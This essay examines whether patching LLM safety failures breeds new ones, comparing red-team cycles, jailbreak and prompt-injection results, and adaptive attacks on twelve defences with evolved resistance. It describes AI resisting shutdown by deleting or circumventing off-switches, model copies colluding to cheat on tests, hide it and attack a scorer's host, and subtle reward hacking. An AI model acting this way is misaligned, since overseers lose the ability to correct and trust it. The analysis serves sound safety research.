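# Does patching AI safety failures breed new ones? Red-team cycles compared with the evolution of resistance

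## How developers find and patch model failures

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore train them to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch what the training misses, but neither safeguard works perfectly. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. *Red-teaming* is deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. A *patch* is a change developers make to the model or its safeguards to stop a failure they have found.

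Much of the practical safety of today's models comes from this loop of finding and fixing failures. But repeated patching might also leave models with failures that are stubborn, hidden or new, much as insects can become resistant to a pesticide that farmers spray year after year, and bacteria to antibiotics. Whether this happens depends partly on the kind of patch, and developers use very different kinds.

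### One turn of the cycle

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the repeated cycle Microsoft used to prepare a family of small models for release. One team collected examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them alongside ordinary data, and ran benchmarks to pick release candidates. A separate red team then attacked the candidates, posing either as an ordinary user who simply asks for harmful content or as a somewhat more skilled one who tries public jailbreaks, simple encodings or a conversation that escalates in small steps. The failures they found guided the next round of training. After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content on a set of the red team's prompts.

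That number is encouraging, but the red team's findings had guided the training, so its prompts were not a clean *held-out test*, meaning a test whose results developers never use to train or tune the model. When the same red team tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, the model resisted common jailbreaks, but role-play spread over several turns still worked in all four languages the team tried.

Developers have since automated much of the search. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) discusses attacks on an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The attacks hide instructions in the pages and emails the agent reads. To find them, OpenAI trained a second language model as the attacker. It drafts an attack, tries it in a simulator, receives a record of how the agent would have reasoned and acted, and revises the draft, repeating this process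 several times. One attack found this way was an email that led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Some attacks are simpler. Kumar, Zunger and colleagues (2025), drawing on red-team work on more than 100 Microsoft products, report that attackers don't need to compute gradients (the calculus by which models learn) to break an AI system.

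Next someone has to reproduce the failure, and here language models differ awkwardly from ordinary software. Most run with some randomness, so the same request can meet a refusal today and an answer tomorrow. A failure is really a frequency. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, which can mean the share of attempts that work or the share of forbidden requests on which at least one attempt works. These can be wildly different numbers. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

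1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

so a jailbreak that works 1% of the time succeeds about 60% of the time for somebody willing to try it 90 times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, who give that example, also ran the experiment. They put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, with no jailbreak at all. Asked once, it produced no harmful answers. Asked 100 times each, it gave at least one answer that an AI judge scored as harmful on half of the requests.

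Measured attack success depends as much on how replies are judged as on the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a less common language. The attacks succeeded on 96% of requests when any reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but on only 2.7% when the reply had to be specific and convincing. In many cases the model had just translated the request back into English. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) finds that the meaning of "attack success" shifts even within single studies. A claim like "the patch cut attack success from 80% to 5%" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attackers had and who judged the replies.

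Once developers can trigger a failure reliably enough, they can turn it into a permanent test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends sorting successful attacks by importance and adding some of them to the regression tests, which developers rerun after every change to check whether old faults have returned. The developers then choose a fix, apply it and retest.

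Replaying a fixed list of old attacks can show that known failures remain fixed, but little else. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system that uses each result to help choose the next test, found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts did on every model where the comparison was possible. The training method in *Safin-1.5* (2026) collects a new set of attacks for each updated model, because earlier updates may have introduced weaknesses.

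Developers continue to monitor models after release and can patch failures quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with two government testing bodies. The American body combined two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with an attack on the model itself and could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) illustrates how a developer might argue that its safeguards are sufficient. In its example, the developer patches every 24 hours, so that someone who finds a *universal jailbreak*, one method that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, may get only a few answers with it before the developer trains the model to resist it.

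### What the different patches change

The most thorough kind of patch is further training, which changes the numerical weights inside the model. Developers show the model examples of the attack and reward it for refusing, or for ignoring the planted instruction and carrying on with its task. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that one class of attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had trained successive versions against automated attackers. A model can become hard to attack by becoming unhelpful, but OpenAI tested for this and found normal capabilities unaffected. The Phi-3 team, however, found that models that refused more harmful prompts tended to refuse more harmless ones too. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts in a standard test and 26.4% of the harmless ones. The tradeoff varies between models, and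 in the same comparison Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts and only 2.4% of the harmless ones.

A *safety classifier* is a smaller model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. Developers can retrain it without changing the main model. Its typical error is the *false positive*, a harmless request that it blocks. Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably innocent, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only those requests, not dangerous ones. It also reports that a patch stopped one bypass of Claude Fable 5 in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless coding requests.

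Developers can also loosen safeguards that block too much. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, generated new training data from them, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught the harmful material. In the company's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

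Adding something to the text the model reads before the user's request takes even less work. The addition can be a plain rule in English, and OpenAI lists such safety instructions among the defences it adjusts when its attacker finds a new attack. It can also be a learned prefix, discussed below.

Developers can restrict who may use a model and for how long, without changing the model or its filter. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model but has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Developers can also ban accounts that set off too many alarms. Because an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once rises with the number of attempts, cutting off a persistent attacker after ten attempts may do more than halving the success rate of each one.

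### A very small patch

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) proposed releasing small fixes for language models between major versions, as software companies do for their products. Their patch is a block of 50 "virtual tokens". An ordinary token is a word or piece of a word, which the model converts into a list of numbers before processing it. A virtual token is a list of numbers that doesn't come from a word, and training can adjust it freely without changing the model's weights.

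The first stage of training trains the prefix to make the flawed model imitate a safer model's answers. The second uses pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to make the safe answer more likely. For a model with seven billion parameters, the prefix increases the parameter count by 0.003% and takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for the whole model. Training took under two hours of processor time.

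The learned prefix was tested on three open models that had first been trained to be over-compliant. On 320 plainly worded harmful requests, the unpatched models gave unsafe answers to 68–70%, and the patched ones to none. Three kinds of jailbreak were then tried on a sample of 100 forbidden behaviours: PAIR, in which an attacking model rewrites the request after each refusal; a simplified version of a method that searches for a string of characters to append; and ready-made templates from a public website. All three succeeded on every request against the unpatched models, with or without a plain written instruction to be safe, and failed on every request against models with the learned prefix.

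The result is striking for so small a fix, but the attacks were fairly weak. PAIR was given five queries per request, while the paper that introduced it has "twenty queries" in its title. No successes in 100 is also statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. Arif and colleagues leave open how the patch would fare against stronger *adaptive attacks*, which attackers revise in response to the particular defence they face. Resistance, if it arises, would show up under these attacks.

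### What evolution needs

In a flask of a million bacteria, ten might already carry a gene for an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. Adding penicillin kills nearly all the bacteria, but those ten survive and no longer have to compete with the rest. They divide and pass on the gene until the flask is full again, now with bacteria that penicillin doesn't kill.

Penicillin here is a *selection pressure*, anything that makes some variants survive or spread more than others. *Resistance* is a heritable ability to survive a treatment, and it spreads because the treatment removes variants that lack it. Farmers and doctors slow it with methods such as refuges (untreated areas where susceptible insects survive and dilute the resistance) and combination therapy (several drugs at once).

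This kind of evolution requires that the bacteria differ, that their offspring inherit the differences, and that the differences affect which bacteria survive. Without inheritance, the process stalls. If the ten had survived only because the drug didn't reach them, their descendants would die at the next dose like any other bacteria.

Jailbreaks meet these conditions fairly well. People write many versions, copy and edit the ones that work, and drop the ones that a patch has stopped. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) roughly estimates the copying from votes on a website where users shared jailbreak prompts. Different prompts come to dominate its daily sample over time. The sample is synthetic and assumes that people choose prompts in proportion to their votes, so it tracks popularity rather than recorded attacks.

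The faults inside a model are a different population, and the comparison with evolved resistance fits them less clearly. They vary, a patch removes some and leaves others, and a new version trained from the old one may well inherit those that remain. But bacteria that survive an antibiotic multiply, and it is not obvious that surviving faults do. If they don't, a patch filters out some faults without causing the rest to spread.

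### Four claims inside one question

"Does fixing breed new failures?" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

A new failure that appears after a patch may reflect *displacement*, in which attackers move to a weakness that was already there. A developer that has kept a copy of the old model can check this simply by running the new attack on it. If the attack works about as well on the old model, and attackers took it up only after the patch, the failure is a case of displacement.

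*Enrichment* means that patching raises the share of remaining faults that are hard to detect. Suppose a model has 100 faults, of which the developer's tests can detect 90, and a patch removes 80 of those 90 and no others. Of the 20 faults left, half are hard to detect, up from a tenth. The model is safer, but a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety than before. To show enrichment, researchers need to count faults without relying on the tests the developer patched against, for instance by planting the faults themselves. They should also report the number of hidden faults along with the share. If the ten hidden faults had become fifteen, the patch would have created new hidden faults or made detectable ones harder to find, which is worse than enrichment alone.

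The claim closest to the farmer's experience is *rebound*, in which the total failure rate returns to its earlier level. Showing a rebound requires repeated measurements with new attacks, the same judge and the same number of tries each time. Reusing old attacks would hide a rebound, and allowing more tries in later rounds would create a false one. The British part of the government testing described above provides a little evidence. From May to August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. According to OpenAI, universal jailbreaks were still possible by the end, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and triggered a large number of alarms. The safeguards seem to have become harder to break, with no sign of a rebound, but the testing lasted only a few months and involved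 one team of attackers.

Finally, the fix itself can have *side effects*, which occur even if attackers don't respond. Kumar and colleagues caution that mitigations may introduce new risks. Developers can detect these by comparing the model just before and just after the patch on harmless requests, on faults they had already fixed, and on attacks that used to fail. Arif and colleagues found a clear case in their own method. Their patch against toxic language, a trained prefix, cut the share of test prompts that drew at least one toxic reply in 25 tries from 100% to 43%. When they trained the prefix further against gender bias and then against harmful requests, the share rose back to 85%, and when they stacked separate patches for the three problems, it reached 93%. The patches for the other two problems caused the increase, which on a chart would look just like a rebound driven by attackers.

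## Theoretical arguments that patches breed new failures, and replies

The worry that patches breed new failures predates ChatGPT. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, explained it using a hypothetical machine that searches through possible actions and picks the one that scores highest on some measure of success.

Suppose the machine's top-scoring action is X, and its designers dislike X. They subtract a large penalty from the score of anything that counts as X, but leave the measure otherwise unchanged. Actions that resemble X usually share whatever made it score well, so when the machine searches again, the new top-scoring action tends to be the one closest to X that avoids the penalty. Yudkowsky called this the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

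As a numerical example, suppose each action is a number *x* with the score 100 − (*x* − 5)². The best action is 5, which scores 100. If the designers ban everything within 0.1 of 5, the best remaining actions lie just outside the ban and score almost 99.99, about 0.01% less than before. If the designers disliked 5 for a reason that applies equally to 5.11, they have gained nothing.

Yudkowsky attached three conditions to the argument. The AI has to be searching through possible actions, so that when one route is closed it finds another. The range of actions has to be too rich for the designers to list everything that resembles the behaviour they want to block. Designers can safely ban a noughts-and-crosses program from playing the centre square, because the board has only nine squares and anyone can check that no other plays quite the same role. The designers must also lack an exact definition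 of what they want. Chess has a rich range of moves, but checkmate defines winning exactly, so chess programmers don't have to keep patching their idea of a good result.

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament whose rules let damaged warships swap places with fuel ships held in reserve. Eurisko used warships as the fuel ships, and this design was so strong that the organisers changed the rules for 1982. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new designs, a damaged ship sank itself to avoid reducing the fleet's agility.

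Some language models fit these conditions better than others. A chatbot that refuses a request isn't searching for another way to answer it. In a jailbreak, a person or an automated attacker does the searching, so a new success after a patch may only mean that the attacker has moved to a different weakness. Agents that learn by trial and error are closer to Yudkowsky's machine, because their training is a search for whatever scores well.

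### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, broadens the idea. It calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple solutions would just make it reappear elsewhere, and traces this resistance to two sources.

One argument is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, and staying switched on is the standard example. If designers write a shutdown function, an AI that can edit its own code deletes it. If they penalise deleting the function, the AI adds another that restarts the AI after each shutdown. If they penalise running after a shutdown, the AI builds a separate agent that continues the work while the original is off. Each penalty blocks one way of staying active but doesn't remove the AI's reason to stay active.

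The other source is the complexity of what people want. Designers who want to make people happy tell an AI to increase smiling, and it proposes pinning people's lips into position. They tell it instead to produce the brain states that usually cause smiles, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes a genetic change that makes the body produce its own opiates. Any short description of the goal may have a highest-scoring outcome that the designers didn't intend.

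Arbital uses "patch-resistant" to warn against simple solutions, and says explicitly that the term doesn't mean unsolvable. In its own historical comparison, researchers eventually found a better solution. Early AI researchers tried to write logical rules for situations such as a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. The rule that an alarm suggests a burglar needed an exception for earthquakes, and the list of exceptions kept growing, which was a sign that the researchers had chosen the wrong representation. Causal models, which represent how burglars and earthquakes each trigger the alarm, covered all those cases compactly.

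A bolder claim in the same entry is that anything designers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break badly at a much higher level. The stories don't establish this, because they concern agents with an explicit score to maximise and, in the shutdown case, the power to rewrite themselves. They also depend on the assumption that every new patch is as narrow as the one before.

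### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, questioned that last assumption with the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner adds the rule "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. After a few more rounds, the owner has added rules for red vases, mauve-turquoise vases and black vases with enamel. Armstrong suggested treating the rules as examples and having the robot work out what they have in common, which is presumably that it shouldn't break vases. Even the first rule requires some generalisation, since the robot has to recognise a white vase in any room and any light.

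The larger hope was that a varied enough set of patches would let a machine infer unwritten prohibitions far removed from them, such as one against imprisoning small children. Armstrong left open whether this is possible and whether the machine might instead learn to manipulate its owner.

One reader of the proposal thought that neural networks might avoid loopholes anyway, because a rule with a loophole is more complicated to learn. For example, "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another reader answered that this works only when the bad rule is the more complicated one. If people reward a machine by pressing a button, a very bad rule, "get the button pressed", may be the simplest one that fits everything the machine has experienced.

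Safety training for current models looks more like Armstrong's proposal than like a penalty on a list of actions, because developers train on examples of refusals and count on the model to refuse requests that weren't among them. Much of the theoretical dispute therefore depends on how far a given patch generalises in practice.

### The aviation argument

Nicholas Decker, who blogs about economics, thinks that narrow fixes are how engineers make things safe. In a passage that Scott Alexander quotes at Astral Codex Ten, Decker writes that "there is no grand theory of why airplanes crash". When metal fatigue causes an engine failure, regulators mandate inspections, and crashes of that kind stop. Engineers also test in advance, build in redundancy and monitor for anything unusual, but they don't try to prevent crashes in types of aircraft that nobody has built. Decker expects AI to be made safe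 the same way and sees little point in pausing development for alignment research.

Alexander replies by asking whether the method would work on Decker. In his story, slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he soon stops doing either. Pleased with their method, the demons plan to make a million copies of him, give them superhuman strength and deal with any new problems as they appear. But Decker behaves because he is weaker than the demons, so his behavior is poor evidence of what a million stronger copies would do.

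Alexander also describes a real case, in which OpenAI was testing a research model on 898 hacking tasks. It ran tens of thousands of copies, each with its own task, that weren't supposed to interact. In June 2026 some copies found a way to communicate. OpenAI noticed the unusual traffic and shut the channel down without working out what was going on. In July the copies found a better channel, and 1,200 of them formed a shared message board where they discussed how to cheat on the test and conceal it. Several hundred joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the code of the program that scored them. The June fix looks like a clear example of the nearest unblocked strategy, since it closed one channel without removing the copies' reason to look for another.

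Alexander also worries that if developers reward a model for success, including on impossible tasks, and penalise it only when they catch it cheating, the model may learn to avoid getting caught. That would be a form of enrichment. Alexander concedes in a footnote that bad behaviour learned in this kind of training doesn't seem to spread immediately to very different settings, and that developers may well remove the impossible tasks that set off the incident.

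Decker's comparison works well for faults that don't respond to inspection, such as metal fatigue, which doesn't move to whichever part of the engine the inspectors skip. Many model failures are similar, such as refusing a harmless question because it contains an alarming word. The comparison is much weaker for attackers, who read the patch notes, and for agents whose training rewards them for getting past a check.

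### Counting the faults

Some of this disagreement arises because people are measuring different quantities. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and the developer's tests can detect 50 of them. A round of fixing removes 90% of the visible faults and, because the fixes generalise a little, 10% of the hidden ones. That leaves 5 visible faults and 45 hidden ones. The hidden share has risen from 50% to 90%, even though the total number of faults has halved.

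This enrichment compounds. Each further round multiplies the ratio of hidden to visible faults by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), so after two rounds it is 81 to 1. The total still falls each round, and removing faults, however unevenly, can't bring it back up to 100.

The count can rebound only if new faults appear. They might come from the fixes themselves, as when the stacked prefixes of Arif and colleagues partly undid one another's effects, or from new abilities that developers add between rounds. Suppose 18 new faults appear after each round, nine visible and nine hidden.

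| Rounds of fixing | Visible, no new faults | Hidden, no new faults | Total, no new faults | Visible, 18 new per round | Hidden, 18 new per round | Total, 18 new per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 14 | 54 | 68 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 | 10.4 | 57.6 | 68 |
| 10 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 76 | 86 |
| 20 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 85 | 95 |

With new faults arriving, the total drops to 68, stays there for a round and then rises slowly back towards 100. The developer's own tests would not detect this, because they would show visible faults falling from 50 to about 10 and staying there, an apparent improvement of 80%.

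The result is sensitive to how well the fixes generalise. If each round removed 60% of the hidden faults instead of 10%, the first round would leave 25 faults in all, and with the same stream of 18 new faults, the total would settle at 25 rather than 100. Armstrong's question about learning from patches is in effect about this percentage.

The example assumes that all faults are equally harmful and equally common. It also assumes that the number of faults is finite, which may not be true even for ordinary software. Finally, it leaves out the possibility that a surviving fault becomes more frequent, which both formal models below allow for.

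### Alignment tests as selection

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens when an alignment test determines which models shape the next generation. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a number *a* for how good it looks on the test and a number *v* for how much good it does in the world. A belief with positive *a* and negative *v* counts as deceptive. In the basic version, both numbers come from a normal distribution, and their correlation, ρ, measures how well the test tracks real value.

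A model's score *F* is roughly the average *a* of the beliefs that the test questions activate. The chance that a model becomes a parent is proportional to

e^(β*F*)

where β sets how strongly the score counts. Children inherit their parent's beliefs. In some versions they also undergo mutation, in which random beliefs from the wider pool replace a few of the inherited ones.

Before any selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

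1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

which is 25% when the test is unrelated to real value and about 10% when ρ is 0.8. Selection then changes the share. With ρ at zero, the simulated populations ended with about 35% deceptive beliefs, because the test favoured everything that looked good, harmful or not. With ρ at 1 they ended with none. The average test score was nearly the same in both cases, somewhere around 0.4. That may be the most useful result in the study, since somebody who saw only the scores couldn't have distinguished the good population from the bad one.

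A later version draws beliefs from three clusters, one benign, one neutral and one deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, about 32% of beliefs were deceptive at the end, which Eicher finds troubling. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the 32% includes any belief with positive *a* and negative *v*, not just those from the deceptive cluster. The neutral cluster is centred close to zero on both numbers, so it would contribute some of these beliefs from the start.

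Mutation gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, the average test score reached 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. But with mutation, real value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083.

The version closest to a red-team cycle lets the testers add questions aimed at deceptive beliefs that have become common. Adding questions alone lowered average real value by 0.060 compared with a fixed test. Improving the testers' ability to tell good beliefs from bad ones reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining new questions, better detection and mutation worked best, raising real value by 0.122 and cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points without lowering scores. Eicher didn't test the three in pairs, so it isn't clear that all of them were necessary.

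These numbers are hard to treat as forecasts because the simulated beliefs act independently, their effects add up, and every model holds the same number of them, as Eicher acknowledges. More fundamentally, developers don't usually breed from a large population of models. They take one model and change its weights in a chosen direction, which can remove even a fault that every member of a population shares. The simulation is a better fit for the wider market, where popular models supply training data and designs for their successors.

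### How traits spread in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This is selection within a single model, acting on possible answers instead of organisms.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out what this does to traits that the grader never scores. A trait here is anything that someone can measure in an answer, such as flattery. Let *s* be the amount of the trait in an answer and *T* its average over all the answers the model might give. Let ω be the factor by which one training step changes an answer's probability, so that ω = 2 means the answer has become twice as likely. The change in the average is then

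Δ*T* = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*]

where E stands for the average over the model's old answers, and Cov, the covariance, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The derivation is short. Weighting the old answers by ω gives the new distribution, so the new average is E[ω(*s* + Δ*s*)]. Subtract the old average, E[*s*]. Because probabilities still have to sum to one, ω averages exactly 1, and E[ω*s*] − E[*s*] is therefore the covariance of ω and *s*.

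Biologists know this as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The first term measures selection. If more flattering answers gain probability, average flattery rises, whether or not flattery had anything to do with the reward. The second term covers changes in the trait score of the same answer. It is zero for traits that can be judged from the text alone, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model produced it.

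The equation also shows how surviving faults could multiply, as resistant bacteria do once their competitors are dead. Suppose an agent works honestly on 60% of its attempts at a task, cheats crudely on 30% and cheats subtly on 10%. Training then eliminates the crude cheating, which the grader can detect. If honest work and subtle cheating replace it in proportion to their original shares, honest work rises to 86% of attempts and subtle cheating to 14%. Total cheating falls from 40% to 14%, but the agent cheats subtly more often than before.

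If subtle cheating also earns more reward than honest work, further training will favour it. If its odds against honest work double twice, it will reach 40% of attempts, and the total failure rate will return to its original level without any new kind of fault. If honest work earns more reward, the same equation predicts that subtle cheating will become less common.

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, where they could calculate everything exactly. A trait with no effect on reward rose when it tended to occur in good answers and fell when it tended to occur in bad ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, rewarding only correct answers. They varied how often the hints were right and measured how far a wrong hint pulled the model's answer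 towards it. The equation's running total closely followed the measured changes.

That is reassuring about the measurements, but the Price equation is an identity. It holds for any training step that doesn't give probability to answers that previously had none, and calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the step. The equation therefore accounts for a change without explaining why a trait and high reward went together. Selection also can't increase a trait that no answer displays. This limit is less strict than it sounds, because a language model gives almost any string of text some tiny probability, but a behaviour that never appears during training gets no direct reward.

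Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, has the same aim but a broader scope. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait rather than its symptoms. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks. One such strategy is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn a high score and acting on it.

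*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, uses a toy model to show how variety could have this effect. In each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about reward or relies on skills specific to that task. Both approaches improve with use, and the improvement partly carries over to similar tasks. With more kinds of task, all of them reinforce reasoning about reward, while each task-specific skill helps on only a few. So if reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the task-specific skills, enough variety will make it dominant.

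Those conditions are far from certain, and the post flags several other assumptions as unrealistic. The toy model assumes that every attempt either involves thinking about reward or does not, that getting better at a task without such thinking does not help attempts that involve it, and that the effects of different tasks simply add up. The evidence from real models is also mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to reproduce an earlier positive result on the open model Olmo 3.

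If the prediction is right, training a model against hundreds of different forms of cheating provides the variety that rewards a general strategy. This is awkward for patching because that strategy could be guessing what the grader will check. It could also be honesty, and the mathematics alone doesn't determine which one training will favour.

The two can look identical from outside. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that sees how to rig a software test, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and so does the work properly. Meinke, a co-author of the framework, counts this as reward-seeking without reward-hacking (taking unintended actions that earn high reward). A patch against rigged tests would seem to have worked perfectly on this model. Tracking traits with equations runs into the same problem, because researchers must first recognise the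 trait, and the faults that matter most here are the ones that tests miss.

### Safety that co-evolves with threats

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) regard most current safety work as reactive patching. In *R2AI*, they propose that safety should develop together with a model's abilities, as an immune system develops through contact with disease, an approach they call *safe-by-coevolution*. The name R2AI stands for "resistant and resilient AI", where resistance means withstanding known threats and resilience means recovering from unforeseen ones. Resistance in this sense is desirable, unlike a pest's resistance to a pesticide.

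Their argument has the form of a mathematical induction. Developers would start with a system whose behaviour is verifiably within a defined safety margin, then design every upgrade to keep the system within that margin, using simulated attacks, feedback and continual training. Repeating this step would keep the system safe as it grows more capable. If it crossed a red line or met a kind of threat the margin didn't allow for, the developers would halt it, redefine the margin and rebuild from a verified checkpoint.

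The design pairs a fast model, which responds in real time, with a slower one that reasons and verifies. A "safety wind tunnel" subjects both to simulated attacks, and over time the fast model learns what the slow one has worked out. Sun and colleagues want one lasting system that improves, whereas Eicher's simulation uses a population of competing models. They also say the immune system is a bad guide in one respect, because biological systems can tolerate individual failures, while a very capable AI might cause irreversible harm the first time it fails.

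In practice, the proposal may differ less from patching than they suggest. When a new attack appears, their system adds it to the training loop to close the weakness, as developers do in an ordinary red-team cycle. The verified margin would set the proposal apart, but the induction is only as reliable as that verification. If each upgrade has a 99% chance of staying within the margin, independently of the others, the chance that 100 upgrades all do so is about 37%. Checking the margin also requires detecting faults that ordinary tests miss. A system with 5 visible faults and 45 hidden ones could pass every check and still be outside the margin.

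## Experiments that test a defence against attackers who adapt to it

Designers often test a new defence on attacks that worked against earlier models. This makes the defence look stronger than it is, because the attacks' developers tuned them to earlier defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of gradient masking. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards a mistake. Some defences distort the gradient, so these attacks fail even though images that fool the classifier still exist.

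A fairer test uses adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) counts an attack as adaptive only if someone builds it after the defence is completely specified. If the developers later change the defence, the attacker has to account for the new version, so an adaptive test is out of date as soon as the developers patch the model.

Designers who tested their defences against adaptive attacks often did it badly. In 2020 a group of researchers defeated thirteen recently published defences for image classifiers, although the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The group chose the thirteen as teaching examples, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a tool that automates part of this work by building attacks from reusable pieces of older ones. On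 10 of 24 defended classifiers, it found 3% to 51% more successful attacks than the best standard tool, and on the rest it did about as well or better.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language-model defences against attackers who adapted to them. The defences were designed to stop jailbreaks or prompt injection, which hides instructions in what a model reads. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

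The defences fall into four families:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a prompt that its designers optimised against known attacks.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that block suspicious text.
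- **Secrets.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while it reads the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of tampering. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless dummy task. If the agent takes the same actions again, the planted text probably caused them.

All the attackers followed the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. One attacker used gradients. Another was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which had 32 sessions of five tries for each target. A third was a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising past attempts, using up to 800 queries per test case. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

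The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded on every harmful request against Circuit Breakers, in every case tested against StruQ and on 98% of requests against RPO. Of the defences here, RPO is the most similar to the learned prefix that Arif and colleagues proposed as a small patch, so its failure is a bad sign for that patch too. MetaSecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and the search raised it to 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's early attempts all failed. It then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them until it could redirect the model about as well as with no defence.

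For the other defences, Nasr and colleagues ran the search on several models, with and without protection. The table gives the share of test cases in which an attack succeeded and the median number of queries before the first success.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
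| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The table leaves out the fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini because its success rate was 0% with every defence and with no defence. A defence that did nothing would therefore have received a perfect score against this attack.

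Some defences still do better than others under adaptive attack. PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That seems a little harsh on Spotlighting, which lowered the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. However, the search's results varied a lot between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

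The human attackers, as a group, did better than the search. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Much of this advantage came from having many people try. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the search beat two of them.

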